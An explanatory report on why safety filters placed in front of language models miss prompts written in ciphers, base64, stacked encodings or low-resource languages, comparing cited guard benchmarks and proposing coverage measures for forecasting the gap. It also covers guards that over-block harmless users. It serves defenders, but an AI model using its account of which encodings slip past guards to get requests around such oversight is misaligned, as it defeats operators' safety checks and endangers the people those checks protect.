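# Forecasting when AI models outgrow input filters for ciphers, encodings and rare languages

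## Encodings, input filters and the gap between them

Most companies that offer large language models to the public put a filter in front of the model. The filter is a second, usually smaller program that inspects each prompt and determines whether to pass it to the model. It fails when a prompt is in a form that the model can read and the filter cannot, such as a simple cipher or a language with few websites. Many filters handle a fixed list of ciphers, encodings and languages, while each new generation of models can read more.

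### One sentence in three forms

An encoding is any rewriting of a text that someone who knows the rule can reverse. Here is a harmless sentence in plain English and in two common encodings.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Plain English | `The museum opens at ten.` |
| Base64 | `VGhlIG11c2V1bSBvcGVucyBhdCB0ZW4u` |
| Letter shift of three | `Wkh pxvhxp rshqv dw whq.` |

The letter shift replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, wrapping from z back to a, so T becomes W and h becomes k. Spaces and full stops don't change. Counting three places back recovers the original text. Julius Caesar used a cipher of this kind. It is easy to break because the English alphabet allows only 25 different shifts, and a patient person can try them all.

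Base64 works on the bits that store the text. Each character of the sentence takes up eight bits, so the three letters of "The" make 24: 01010100 01101000 01100101. Base64 splits these into four groups of six, 010101 000110 100001 100101, which are the numbers 21, 6, 33 and 37. It then looks up each number in an alphabet of 64 symbols (the capitals, the small letters, the ten digits, plus and slash) and gets V, G, h and l. Every three characters become four, so the 24 characters of the sentence become 32. Engineers used Base64 to send images and attachments through channels that carry only text, not to keep them secret. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out the standard form. Base64 is common on the web, so it appears in a model's web training text even if nobody deliberately includes it.

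A filter that searches for the word "museum" won't find it in either encoded version. The filter's author could easily add a rule that undoes base64 and another that tries the 25 shifts. But anyone can make up a new encoding in a minute by pairing the letters with symbols they choose, so no list of such rules is ever complete.

### Low-resource languages

Unencoded text raises a similar difficulty when it is in a low-resource language, meaning a natural language with little text available for training models. Researchers use the term loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) surveyed papers and found definitions that draw on four different aspects: social and political history, human and digital resources, artifacts such as data and linguistic knowledge, and speakers' say in the technology built for them. The amount of text matters most for filters, because both the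 filter and the model learn from text, but quality matters too. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) points out that the data for low-resource languages such as Swahili and Burmese is often poor and unrepresentative as well as scarce.

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examined FineWeb2, a collection of more than four billion web documents in languages other than English. Russian accounts for 13.3% of it and French for about 7%, while Africa's more than 2,000 languages together make up less than 0.5%. The amount of text also varies widely among African languages. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) counted about 258 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Yoruba, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria, across three web collections. English passes a billion in one of those collections alone. Swahili has 2.9 billion across the three, about eleven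 times as much as Yoruba, yet both are labelled "low-resource". Forecasts therefore have to treat each language separately, because the label alone predicts little about when a model will read a given language well.

*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) counts base64 and letter shifts as "cipher languages" and treats them alongside natural languages with little data. The grouping makes sense for a filter's designer, because both kinds of text are unlike most of what the filter learned from. But a short rule turns English into base64 and back, whereas a model can learn Yoruba only from exposure. Also, almost everyone who writes to a chatbot in Yoruba does so simply because they speak it, so a filter that treats the language itself as suspicious harms ordinary users.

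### What a guard is and where it sits

A guard is a separate filter or classifier that judges whether a prompt or an answer is safe. The target model is the model that answers the user and that the guard protects. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard as reading the prompt before or alongside the target model and returning a verdict. The operator decides what to do with the verdict. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a family of openly available guards, lists blocking, logging, rerouting and escalation among the options.

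*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the full path of a customer's request through a system now running at Uber. The request, sometimes with data about the session attached, goes first to an input guard. Only if the guard lets it through can the agent start work. The agent is one or more language models that can also look things up and operate other software. Its finished response then goes to an output guard, and the customer sees nothing until that guard has given its verdict.

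Every millisecond a guard takes therefore adds to the wait, which is the main reason guards are small. The Uber team wanted verdicts in under 100 milliseconds. Commercial models on outside servers could not meet that limit consistently, so the team chose a model it could run itself. That model has about 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), of which only about 3 billion are active for any one token, and its median time was 95 milliseconds. A closely related model took 150. The slower model was better at stopping attacks, wrongly approving 7% of the adversarial test queries compared with 15% for the chosen model. It also turned away slightly more legitimate customers, so speed was not the only consideration, but its latency alone put it over the team's limit.

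The guard in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) is still smaller and does not generate text. A compact model turns the prompt into a list of numbers in about 35 milliseconds, and a simple classifier sorts the result in a little over two. The compact model was built for English, but the classifier also relies on it for prompts in other languages or in code. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) notes that guards which generate their verdicts with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters are substantially slower than lightweight classifiers. The two models of *HaloGuard 1.0* have 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. The popular text guards that Verma and colleagues compared had roughly 1 to 13 billion, and the main model in the same experiments had 70 billion.

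Cost also keeps guards small, because few operators will pay for a second full-sized model just to classify text. A guard has to run on every prompt, including the great majority that are harmless, and one that also checks answers runs twice per exchange.

### The gap

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways a guard can miss a harmful prompt in encoded form. In a capability failure, the guard never recovers the content. In a policy failure, it recovers the harmful content but still returns "safe". The two look identical from outside because the prompt gets through either way, but they need different fixes. Further training on which verdicts to give can fix a policy failure but not a capability failure, because the guard still can't read the content.

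Capability failures in particular should multiply as target models improve, and results from Azime and colleagues give an idea of how fast. They report scores for two successive generations of Google's open Gemma models, both with 27 billion parameters, on seven tasks in 14 African languages. The average score rose from 43.5 for Gemma 2 to 52.6 for Gemma 3, while the English score hardly moved (80.6 and 79.5). Most of the gain was in understanding. Reading comprehension rose from 52.1 to 62.4, but translation *into* the African languages fell from 39.1 to 33.1. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and both are well behind the current frontier. Still, Gemma 3 read these languages markedly better than a Gemma 2 model of the same size, and a guard built to match Gemma 2 would not have improved along with it.

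*HaloGuard 1.0* rightly counts the separation of guard and target model as a practical advantage, but it also contributes to the gap. An operator can update the guard without touching the model, but can also install a new model without updating the guard. Nothing in the system will then alert the operator, because the guard's results on the old tests stay the same.

### Mismatched generalization

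*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the underlying idea when it proposed two explanations for why safety-trained models could still produce harmful answers. One was that a model's objectives can conflict, for instance when following an instruction would mean not refusing. The other, which the paper called mismatched generalization, was that safety training covers less ground than a model's general abilities. Developers first train a model on an enormous and varied body of text, which gives it those abilities, and then do safety training on far less material of a much narrower kind. The model can therefore handle unusual inputs on which it has never practised refusing. Early studies found that models of that time sometimes answered harmful requests in unusual encodings or low-resource languages that they would have refused in plain English.

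GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the main models in that work, are long out of date, and their failure rates are no guide to current systems. The argument has held up better. Wei and colleagues did not expect scale alone to solve the problem, and wrote that it might even worsen the mismatch unless safety training broadened along with the models' abilities. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

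That explanation concerned a mismatch between two kinds of training inside a single model. With a guard, the mismatch is between two models. A target model that fails to refuse an encoded request has at least read it, so further safety training can build on that ability. A small guard may be unable to read the request at all. Parity is hard to reach because the operator chose the guard for being smaller and faster than the target model. Wider training does help. *HaloGuard 1.0* covers 46 languages, with safe and unsafe examples in each, so that the guard does not learn to treat a foreign language as a sign of bad intent. But nothing limits the target model to the languages chosen for the guard.

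### Fluency, readable encodings and coverage

Three terms are enough to make the gap something one can forecast. Fluency is how accurately a model recovers the meaning of text in a given encoding or language. One could measure fluency in base64 by giving the model a hundred encoded sentences like the one about the museum and counting how many it decodes correctly. Fluency covers only reading, because the Gemma scores show that reading and writing can move in opposite directions. It is also a matter of degree, since a model may understand short sentences in a cipher but fail to follow long ones.

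An encoding counts as readable when the target model's fluency in it exceeds a stated threshold, such as 80 of the hundred sentences. The threshold is a judgement call, but a low one is the cautious choice for a defender, because a model that understands only the gist of a request may already be able to act on it.

Coverage is the weighted share of encodings readable by the target model that the guard can also judge correctly. The weights allow common encodings to count for more than obscure ones. Encodings that the target model cannot read are excluded because prompts written in them do no damage. The same definitions apply to languages.

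In a hypothetical case where all encodings are weighted equally, a target model reads ten encodings and the guard handles eight of them, so coverage is 80%. If the operator then installs a new model that reads sixteen, coverage falls to 50%, even though the guard still handles the same eight as well as before.

Pal and colleagues expect any unchanging guard to lose effectiveness because attackers find new methods and ordinary users change their habits. In the invented case, the attackers and users stayed the same, and the operator only upgraded the product. An enumerative guard, which handles only the encodings or languages on a fixed list, is the most vulnerable to this kind of loss. It is also the easiest to make predictions about, because its list doesn't change. The forecaster still has to estimate how quickly upgrades add to the encodings and languages the model can read, and therefore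 how long a list written today will keep coverage above the lowest level the operator accepts.

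## How list-based input filters work and how much they catch

An enumerative guard searches the prompt for patterns on its list, applies the matching decoder to any it finds, and passes the decoded text to a classifier. Any of these steps can fail, so a guard can misclassify a prompt even when the prompt's encoding is on its list.

### Spotting, decoding and classifying

The guard in *Reflex-Guard* shows the steps clearly because its designers kept each one simple for speed. A preprocessor uses regular expressions (short formulas that describe the shape of a string) to check every prompt for three named patterns: base64, strings of noise added to a request, and requests framed as research or teaching. Only base64 is an encoding. When the preprocessor finds base64, it decodes that stretch and puts the word "DECODED" in front of the result. It leaves noise in place, and research framing only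 raises a flag that can make a later step stricter. All this takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

The guard's small model then converts the text into 384 numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. A classifier trained on 13,000 harmful and 13,000 harmless prompts uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the prompt is harmful. The guard blocks the prompt if that probability is 0.25 or higher.

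The guard blocked all 100 harmful base64 prompts with its decoder, but the same classifier blocked only 7 without it. Removing the decoder lowered the average probability of harm that the classifier assigned from 0.63 to 0.09, which is similar to its scores for harmless text.

Detecting encoded text is harder than it looks. The formula in *Reflex-Guard* tests whether a prompt contains four consecutive characters from the base64 alphabet. Taken literally, it would match almost any English sentence, because that alphabet includes ordinary letters. For example, "museum" contains "muse", which decodes to the byte values 154, 235 and 30, none of which is a letter. A working detector needs a further condition, such as a minimum length or a check that the decoded bytes form readable text. Even the readability check can fail on hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two symbols. The letters "Th"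 become 5468, which a base64 decoder turns into a single Chinese character that is valid text but unrelated to the original.

*Reflex-Guard* names hexadecimal and ROT13, which shifts each letter by thirteen places, among the encodings that hide text from filters, but its preprocessor decodes only base64. A prompt in hexadecimal or ROT13 would reach the classifier undecoded or wrongly decoded. The best available guide to how often such prompts would be blocked is the result without a decoder, which was 7 in 100.

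### Lists inside the training data

A guard can also be list-based without having any decoders if its designers train it on encoded examples, which puts the list in the model's weights. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, trained a small guard for Russian and English this way. They rewrote training examples with eight kinds of disguise, including transliteration, inserted symbols and text typed on the wrong keyboard layout. As in HaloGuard's training data, they disguised both safe and unsafe examples so that the guard would not learn to block text just because it was disguised.

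That precaution only partly worked. The guard wrongly blocked 1.6% of harmless requests in normal Russian, but 26.2% of those typed in the wrong keyboard layout. Forgetting to switch the keyboard is a common mistake, so real users would have harmless requests blocked.

The evaluation also used eight disguises, five of them from the training list. The three new ones were converting the text to lower case, converting it to upper case, and rewording it informally. These changes are so mild that the test gives little evidence about performance on unfamiliar kinds of encoding.

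Oblakov and colleagues ran fifteen guards on the same Russian requests with and without disguises. Twelve missed a larger share of the harmful requests when they were disguised. The team's own guard's miss rate rose from 5% to 13%, and that of the largest Qwen3Guard model rose from 8% to 15%. The other three, all versions of Meta's Llama Guard, missed fewer harmful requests when they were disguised but blocked more harmless ones. Llama Guard 4's false alarm rate rose from 7% to 24%. The team wrote the test prompts and used them during development, which favours its own guard in any ranking but is less likely to explain the pattern across the other fourteen.

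### Languages on the list

The languages a filter supports also form a list. *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish, lists the eight that Llama Guard supports: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built a guard for 17 languages: the same eight plus Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian and Swedish. Neither list includes Swahili or Yoruba.

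Most of PolyGuard's 1.91 million training examples are machine translations. Kumar and colleagues translated an English safety dataset with two openly available models and kept its safety labels. Speakers of each language rated a sample of 50 items, and the translations averaged 81 out of 100. The method is cheap, but it needs a translation system that already handles the language well, which low-resource languages tend to lack.

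Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists 119 supported languages and dialects, but its safety training is narrower. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), the team translated its safety data into 15 additional languages. Chinese and English make up almost half of the training examples, and thirteen languages, including those two, make up all but 5.64%. For most of the 119, then, the guard relies on what the underlying Qwen3 model learned about the language in general training.

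Guard models can work fairly well in less common languages. The largest Qwen3Guard model scored 92.1 on toxic prompts in English and averaged 83.9 over 30 less common languages. (These are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that were right.) On the same material, PolyGuard fell from 91.2 to 78.6, and WildGuard, an earlier guard, fell from 93.9 to 37.5. Qwen3Guard's 83.9 counts its middle verdict, "controversial", as unsafe. When that verdict counts as safe, the average for the 30 languages drops to 43.9, against 74.8 in English. The guard evidently labels a larger share of harmful prompts "controversial" outside the main languages, so an operator who picks the lenient setting to please English-speaking users could lose most of the protection in other languages.

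Listing a language doesn't guarantee useful coverage either. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested guards in eleven of PolyGuard's 17 languages, using hateful sentences that contain no slurs or insults and harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. Their main measure is the probability that a guard ranks a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. PolyGuard scored only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi, compared with an average of 0.81 in the other nine languages. Native speakers judging the same sentences scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi on a comparable scale.

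The Hindi sentences were in Latin letters, as much informal Hindi online is. A list entry for "Hindi" doesn't distinguish between the language's two scripts, and a guard may be able to handle only one. Going from the smallest Qwen3Guard model to the largest raised the average from 0.65 to 0.81 in the nine better-served languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, and not at all in romanised Hindi.

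The guards' designers built them to screen requests to a chatbot, which is a different task from spotting subtle hate speech. All three researchers also have ties to Tuteliq, which develops moderation systems of the kind the paper favours, although they did not test its products. Neither the difference in task nor these ties explain why results were so much worse in two listed languages than in the other nine. A forecaster should therefore count a language as covered only after testing the guard in it.

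### Stacked encodings

A sender can also apply one encoding on top of another, which is mostly impossible with natural languages. The order usually affects the result. Shifting "The" by three letters gives "Wkh", which base64 turns into "V2to". Applying base64 first gives "VGhl", which the shift turns into "YJko".

Suppose there are ten transformations and a sender may apply up to three in a row, with repeats allowed. There are 10 ways to use one, 10 × 10 = 100 ways to use two and 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ways to use three, for a total of 1,110. A guard that lists only the ten single transformations, and undoes each in a single pass, covers 10 of the 1,110, or 0.9%. Some sequences produce the same result (shifting letters by three and then by four is the same as shifting them by seven), so there are fewer than 1,110 different encodings, but the guard still covers only a tiny proportion of them.

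The remedy is to run the decoder again on its own output until nothing on the list applies. With the same ten entries, a decoder that repeats can in principle undo all 1,110 sequences. But if senders have an eleventh transformation that is not on the list, the decoder fails on any sequence that contains it, and the share of sequences it misses grows with each added layer.

| Layers | Sequences from ten transformations | Sequences from eleven | Share of the eleven-transformation sequences that ten entries can undo |
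|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 91% |
| 2 | 100 | 121 | 83% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,331 | 75% |
| Up to 3 | 1,110 | 1,463 | 76% |

The share for exactly *k* layers is (10/11)^*k*, because every layer has to be one of the ten known transformations.

Repeated decoding takes little compute when each layer has a recognisable shape, but a letter shift produces ordinary letters and spaces, which a regular expression can't distinguish from an unfamiliar language. The decoder then has to try every entry in its list, and ten entries over three such layers produce up to 1,110 candidate texts. The guard in *Reflex-Guard* needs about 38 milliseconds per text, so classifying them all one after another would take about 42 seconds. Each candidate could also cause a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flagged one piece of gibberish in a thousand, and the errors were independent, 1,110 attempts would produce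 at least one false alarm 67% of the time. A quick test for recognisable words can remove nearly all the candidates before they reach the classifier, which makes the problem manageable for ten entries and three layers, though it gets worse quickly with more of either.

Some individual ciphers have too many possible keys to list. A letter shift has only 25 versions, but a cipher that scrambles the whole alphabet has 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 keys, or about 4 × 10^26. Solving one requires statistics about the language rather than a lookup.

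As long as models find stacked encodings difficult, these counts overstate the coverage lost to stacking, because they weight every sequence equally and include those the target model cannot read.

### Scores in 73 languages and ciphers

Verma and colleagues measured how well existing guards handle such inputs, as a comparison for their own detector, which uses the target model's internal state. They translated seven English benchmarks into 52 other natural languages and 20 ciphers, making 73 "languages" including English. Fourteen of the 20 ciphers shift letters by one to seven places in either direction, so the cipher average mostly reflects results on letter shifts. The others include base64, hexadecimal and minor alterations such as replacing letters with digits.

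The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the guards. The last two rows are reference points calculated for a filter that ignores the text.

| Guard | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
| WildGuard | 81.4 | 43.5 | 16.5 |
| PolyGuard | 94.5 | 79.2 | 21.3 |
| AegisGuard (Defensive) | 88.1 | 76.3 | 83.2 |
| *Never flags anything* | *about 14* | *about 14* | *about 14* |
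| *Flags everything* | *about 86* | *about 86* | *about 86* |

The reference rows matter because most of the test material is harmful. One classifier in the comparison flagged almost nothing and scored close to zero on five of the seven benchmarks and close to 50 on the other two. This implies that the five contain only harmful prompts and that about half the prompts in the other two are harmless. A filter that flags nothing therefore averages (5 × 0 + 2 × 50) / 7, or about 14, and one that flags everything averages (5 × 100 + 2 × 50) / 7, or about 86.

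The first three guards are nearly useless against ciphers on this scale. Llama Guard 3's score of 24.7 is what a filter would get by flagging 15% of the prompts at random. PolyGuard's score is equivalent to flagging 10% at random, and WildGuard's to flagging 3%.

The apparent exception, Nvidia's AegisGuard, scored 83.2 on ciphered text, but a filter could get that score by flagging 96% of all ciphered text without decoding any of it. That score belongs to the Defensive version, which treats doubtful prompts as unsafe. The Permissive version treats them as safe and scored 44.2. A gap that large suggests that ciphered text mostly ended up in the doubtful category, though the averages can't prove this and AegisGuard may decode a little. Anyone who chooses a filter by its cipher score alone could end up with one that blocks programmers who paste in harmless base64. A fair test needs to include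 harmless prompts in the same encodings and report false alarms separately.

The scores in natural languages are more informative. PolyGuard's 94.5 is well above what a filter could score by flagging every input, so it must be distinguishing harmful inputs from harmless ones. WildGuard's score falls by almost half from high-resource to low-resource languages, while Llama Guard 3's falls by only about six points.

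### Looking inside two guards

Zhang and colleagues tried to find out why Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard let prompts through, which accuracy scores don't show. They took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, with 100 harmless ones on matching topics, and rewrote all 200 in 19 ways. Twelve of these were ciphers and other character encodings, including base64 and several letter shifts. Two changed the order of the words or letters. Five made only surface changes, such as replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. A fixed sentence in front of each prompt named the encoding.

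This table shows how many of the 100 harmful requests each guard blocked in a selection of these forms.

| Form | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 98 | 99 |
| Look-alike letters | 92 | 75 |
| Invisible characters between letters | 83 | 71 |
| Accent-like marks added | 79 | 25 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 73 |
| Twelve ciphers and character encodings | 0 to 2 | 0 |

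A guard's decode gap is its block rate on plain text minus its block rate on the same text encoded. For look-alike letters, the gap is 6 points for Llama Guard 3 and 24 for WildGuard. For the ciphers, it is between 96 and 99 points, close to the maximum. The plain-text rates somewhat overstate how well the guards recognize harmful requests, because Llama Guard 3 also blocked 23 of the 100 harmless requests and WildGuard blocked 45.

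Zhang and colleagues examined the guards' internal activations to see whether the guards had recovered the content. Activations are the numbers that each of a guard's 32 layers produces while it processes a prompt. The researchers trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to separate harmful from harmless plain-English requests using only those numbers, then applied it to the encoded versions. They did not retrain it on encoded text, because a retrained probe could have picked up any difference between the two groups, even if the guard had not recovered the content. If the original probe still works, the harmful content has probably survived the encoding and is present in the guard's activations. The same run also produces the guard's verdict, so each prompt yields both measurements.

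The probe initially passed a standard test for 17 of the 19 encodings in Llama Guard 3 and 12 of the 19 in WildGuard. In this test, the researchers shuffled the labels 200 times and checked whether the probe did better with the real ones. If the researchers had stopped there, they would have concluded that both guards can interpret text in most of the encodings but still let it through.

Most of this result came from differences in prompt length. The harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and that difference remains after encoding, so a probe that detected only length would have done better than chance. When the researchers shuffled labels only among prompts of similar length, 6 and 7 encodings were left.

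The next control tested whether the general-purpose models from which the two guards were built could write out the decoded text. One failed completely on 12 of the 19 encodings and the other on 14. The probe presumably had nothing to find in those encodings, so its scores on them serve as a baseline. Requiring a clear margin above that baseline left four encodings for each guard. Llama Guard 3 had appeared to recognise 77% of the harmful requests in one letter shift while blocking none, which had been the study's most striking result. The new requirement ruled that result out, and the underlying model could not decode the shift at all.

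The probe had another unfair advantage. It had trained on the plain versions of the test requests, so it might have been recognising individual requests rather than harmfulness in general. Zhang and colleagues retrained it on the plain versions of half the requests and tested it on encoded versions of the other half. The best ranking score fell from 0.985 to 0.845, and Llama Guard 3 lost one more encoding.

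The last check was whether the sentence naming the encoding could itself trigger a block. WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless, unencoded requests when they carried the sentence about accent-like marks, but only 25 of the harmful requests that had such marks. Its blocks on that encoding therefore weren't evidence that it had read the requests, so that encoding was excluded too.

Three encodings per guard passed every check, including reversed word order, which was included only for comparison because it leaves each word intact. The clearest policy failure was on text with invisible characters, where 8 of 100 harmful requests in Llama Guard 3 and 7 of 100 in WildGuard showed recovered content but received a "safe" verdict. The counts were 17 and 23 before the probe had to work on unseen requests. For look-alike letters, the range of estimates included zero.

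The guards blocked almost none of the ciphers, but Zhang and colleagues count the ciphers as unmeasured rather than as a capability failure, because the probe could not establish whether either guard had recovered the content. A probe of this kind detects information only if it is represented in a simple (linear) way at the layer and position the researchers examine, so it would miss content represented in a more complicated form.

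That is the right way to report the experiment, but a defender can reasonably conclude that the guards probably failed on most of the ciphers because they couldn't decode them. The underlying models couldn't decode most of these ciphers even when asked to, and safety training is unlikely to have taught the guards to do it. This explanation is still uncertain, especially for the few ciphers that the underlying models could partly decode.

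The study also found little sign that either guard blocks text just because it looks odd, which fits their low cipher scores in the comparison by Verma and colleagues. AegisGuard's behaviour in that comparison is evidently not typical.

### Different failures, different repairs

The remedy for a capability failure is a decoder or a more capable underlying model, and the remedy for a policy failure is more safety training or a different threshold.

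*Reflex-Guard* seems to contain one case of each. Adding the base64 decoder raised the number of blocks from 7 to 100 with the same classifier. This does not quite prove a capability failure. Zhang and colleagues point out that an external decoder would also help a guard that had recovered the content but failed to act on it. But a compact English model with 33 million parameters almost certainly can't decode base64 by itself.

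The requests framed as research were in plain English, so a decoder would not have changed them. The guard blocked none of the 60 at the usual threshold of 0.25 and all of them at 0.03. It had scored them well above harmless prompts, with an average probability of harm of 0.05 compared with 0.002, but the usual threshold was too high to block them. The paper reports no false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts at 0.03. That is hard to reconcile with its finding that about one in twenty of the prompts blocked at 0.25 was harmless, and lowering the threshold would probably block more harmless prompts.

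Training a guard to return "unsafe" for ciphers it cannot read can do damage, because it can only learn to block text by appearance, whether or not the content is harmful. Its score on a benchmark that contains only harmful prompts would then rise, and the operator might believe that the problem was solved.

Improving the guard's judgement helps with every encoding it can read, now or later, while adding a decoder helps only with that decoder's encoding and its combinations with encodings already on the list.

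## How well models read ciphers and encodings

An input filter only needs to handle encodings that the target model can read. There are three ways a model can read an encoding. It may have memorized common patterns that appeared often in its training data, it may infer the rule from examples in the prompt, or it may write and run a program to decode the text. Older tests mostly leave out the third method, so their scores understate what a model with access to tools can read.

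### Three routes to reading

A large model can read a lot of base64 from memory. Base64 encodes characters in groups of three, so a word has essentially three base64 forms, depending on where in a group it starts. The model can memorise those forms for thousands of common words and recognise "The" in `VGhl` directly. It cannot memorise random strings, such as passwords, because there are too many of them.

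To read a cipher from examples, a model has to infer the rule and then apply it. Given that `nvtfvn` stands for "museum" and `ufo` for "ten", it has to notice that each letter has moved one place along the alphabet, then use that rule to decode `pqfot` without mistakes. Applying the rule is harder for language models than it looks, because they take in text as tokens, which often contain several letters, rather than as individual letters. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can work letter by letter, which helps them both infer and apply the rule.

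Even a low error rate per character makes a mistake likely somewhere in a long text. Suppose a model gets each character right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It would then decode a 134-character text perfectly with probability 0.99^134, or 26%. To have a 90% chance, it would need to get each character right 99.92% of the time.

A program removes this problem because it applies the rule in the same way to every character, so the model only has to write the program correctly once. A model that can run code can therefore read any encoding, even a new one, if it is given the decoding algorithm and any key. The program is usually a few lines long.

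Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found that even GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, often gave the wrong text for a letter shift that it could program correctly. They told it to write a Python function for the shift and to give the resulting text in the same response. When they ran the functions, every one produced the right text, whatever the shift.

Some systems give the model ready-made decoders, so it doesn't have to program its own. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026), which tests how well models analyse malicious scripts for security teams, supplies decoders for base64, hexadecimal and letter shifts, among others, with the instruction that "guessed decodings are not acceptable".

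Code helps only once the model knows which decoder to use. *ACTS* (2026) tested whether a model could identify a cipher from the enciphered text alone. The model was right 30.8% of the time, against 69.2% for a random forest, a conventional statistical classifier. It apparently relied mostly on the size of the text, and was less reliable than a fixed rule based on size would have been. A model with tools can instead try decoders one after another and check which result makes sense, but it doesn't need to if the prompt names the encoding.

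If the target model can run code, it can read an unlimited number of encodings, and any fixed list covers almost none of them when all encodings are weighted equally. A forecast then depends mostly on the weights, which have to reflect which encodings people actually send.

### Letter shifts and familiarity

Musawi and Lu mainly wanted to separate memory from the ability to apply a rule. A shift of three, the one Caesar used, appears on the web far more often than other shifts. They had GPT-4o encode and decode 25 texts in ordinary English words and 25 in made-up words such as "rakibo", using several different shifts. The prompt always stated the shift. The table gives the percentage of answers that were completely correct when the model could write out its working.

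| Task | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding English words | 100 | 80 | 68 |
| Decoding made-up words | 28 | 40 | 32 |
| Encoding English words | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoding made-up words | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The rule is no harder to apply as the shift goes from three to nine, and it works the same way on made-up words as on real ones. A model that followed it would therefore score about the same in every column. With 25 texts per cell, the difference between 28 and 40 could easily be chance, but the drop from English to made-up words is far too large to be.

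GPT-4o had evidently learned the rule, because the tables were correct when the researchers had it write out the letter correspondences before its answer. Even so, only 10% of its answers for English texts were right at a shift of six and 2% at a shift of nine, averaged over encoding and decoding. Putting fifty worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference either. The open models in the study, with up to 70 billion parameters, failed almost completely.

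The score of 100 for English in a shift of three is the relevant one for a guard's designer, even though contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, is usually a reason to distrust a score. A model that reads this shift from memory can still read harmful requests written in it, because they consist of ordinary words. The score does not show that the model can read a shift of nine. Scores on made-up words are a better guide to how well a model without tools will read an encoding new to it.

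### CipherBank and the models of 2024

In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could work out a cipher from examples. They enciphered 262 texts containing private details, such as names, passport numbers and salaries, in nine ways each, making 2,358 problems. Each prompt gave three plain texts with their enciphered versions, followed by a new text to decipher. An answer counted as correct only if every character matched.

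The models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly useful as a record of how well models read ciphers at the start of 2025. The scores are percentages and cover six of the nine ciphers.

| Cipher | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROT13 | 38 | 73 | 60 | 83 |
| Atbash (a becomes z, b becomes y) | 3 | 59 | 79 | 75 |
| Reversed text | 25 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
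| Neighbouring characters swapped | 2 | 0 | 32 | 7 |
| Each letter replaced by two that average to it | 0 | 24 | 50 | 5 |
| Vigenère | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| *All nine ciphers* | *8.8* | *25.9* | *40.6* | *45.1* |

DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 were reasoning models, while the other two answered without a long chain of working. Reasoning models generally did better, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first overall, and the ranking changes from one encoding to another. Claude was more than four times as good as o1 at reading text backwards, and o1 was ten times as good as Claude at the cipher that uses averages. With a threshold of 80% correct, ROT13 would count as readable only for Claude. A guard's designer therefore needs to know which encodings each model can read, as well as its overall average.

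Newer wasn't always better, either. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 6.4%, down from 8.8% for the August version in the table.

Without a program to help it, the best model scored only 7% on the Vigenère cipher, even though each example in the prompt reveals the keyword. The cipher shifts each letter by an amount that follows the keyword. The keyword "cab" gives shifts of two, none and one in rotation, so "museum" becomes "outgun". The first *m* moves two places to *o*, and the last moves one place to *n*. Subtracting the plain letters from the enciphered ones gives the shifts, and a program of a few lines could do this.

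The cipher based on averages, on which o1 scored 50%, was one of three that Li and colleagues invented. They modelled it on a puzzle that OpenAI had published to show off o1, so o1 may well have been trained on something similar. That makes its score weaker evidence that it could infer an entirely new rule. This concern applies less to DeepSeek-R1's 24%, though the puzzle had been public for months by the time R1 came out.

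Li and colleagues also repeated the test with the algorithm named in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 gained 32 points and o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, gained 14, while Claude gained only 5. Many of R1's failures must have come from not identifying the algorithm. This matters for forecasts because, if a test withholds the name, R1 will score poorly on encodings that it can read fairly well once it knows what they are.

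### Exact match and gist

Exact matching is a poor measure of the danger because a model may need only the gist of a request to act on it. Li and colleagues saw models make errors that would not stop them from understanding a request. Models replaced words with synonyms, which scores zero even though it keeps the meaning. Chat models also tended to drop, add or rearrange words, and both kinds of model often got people's names wrong.

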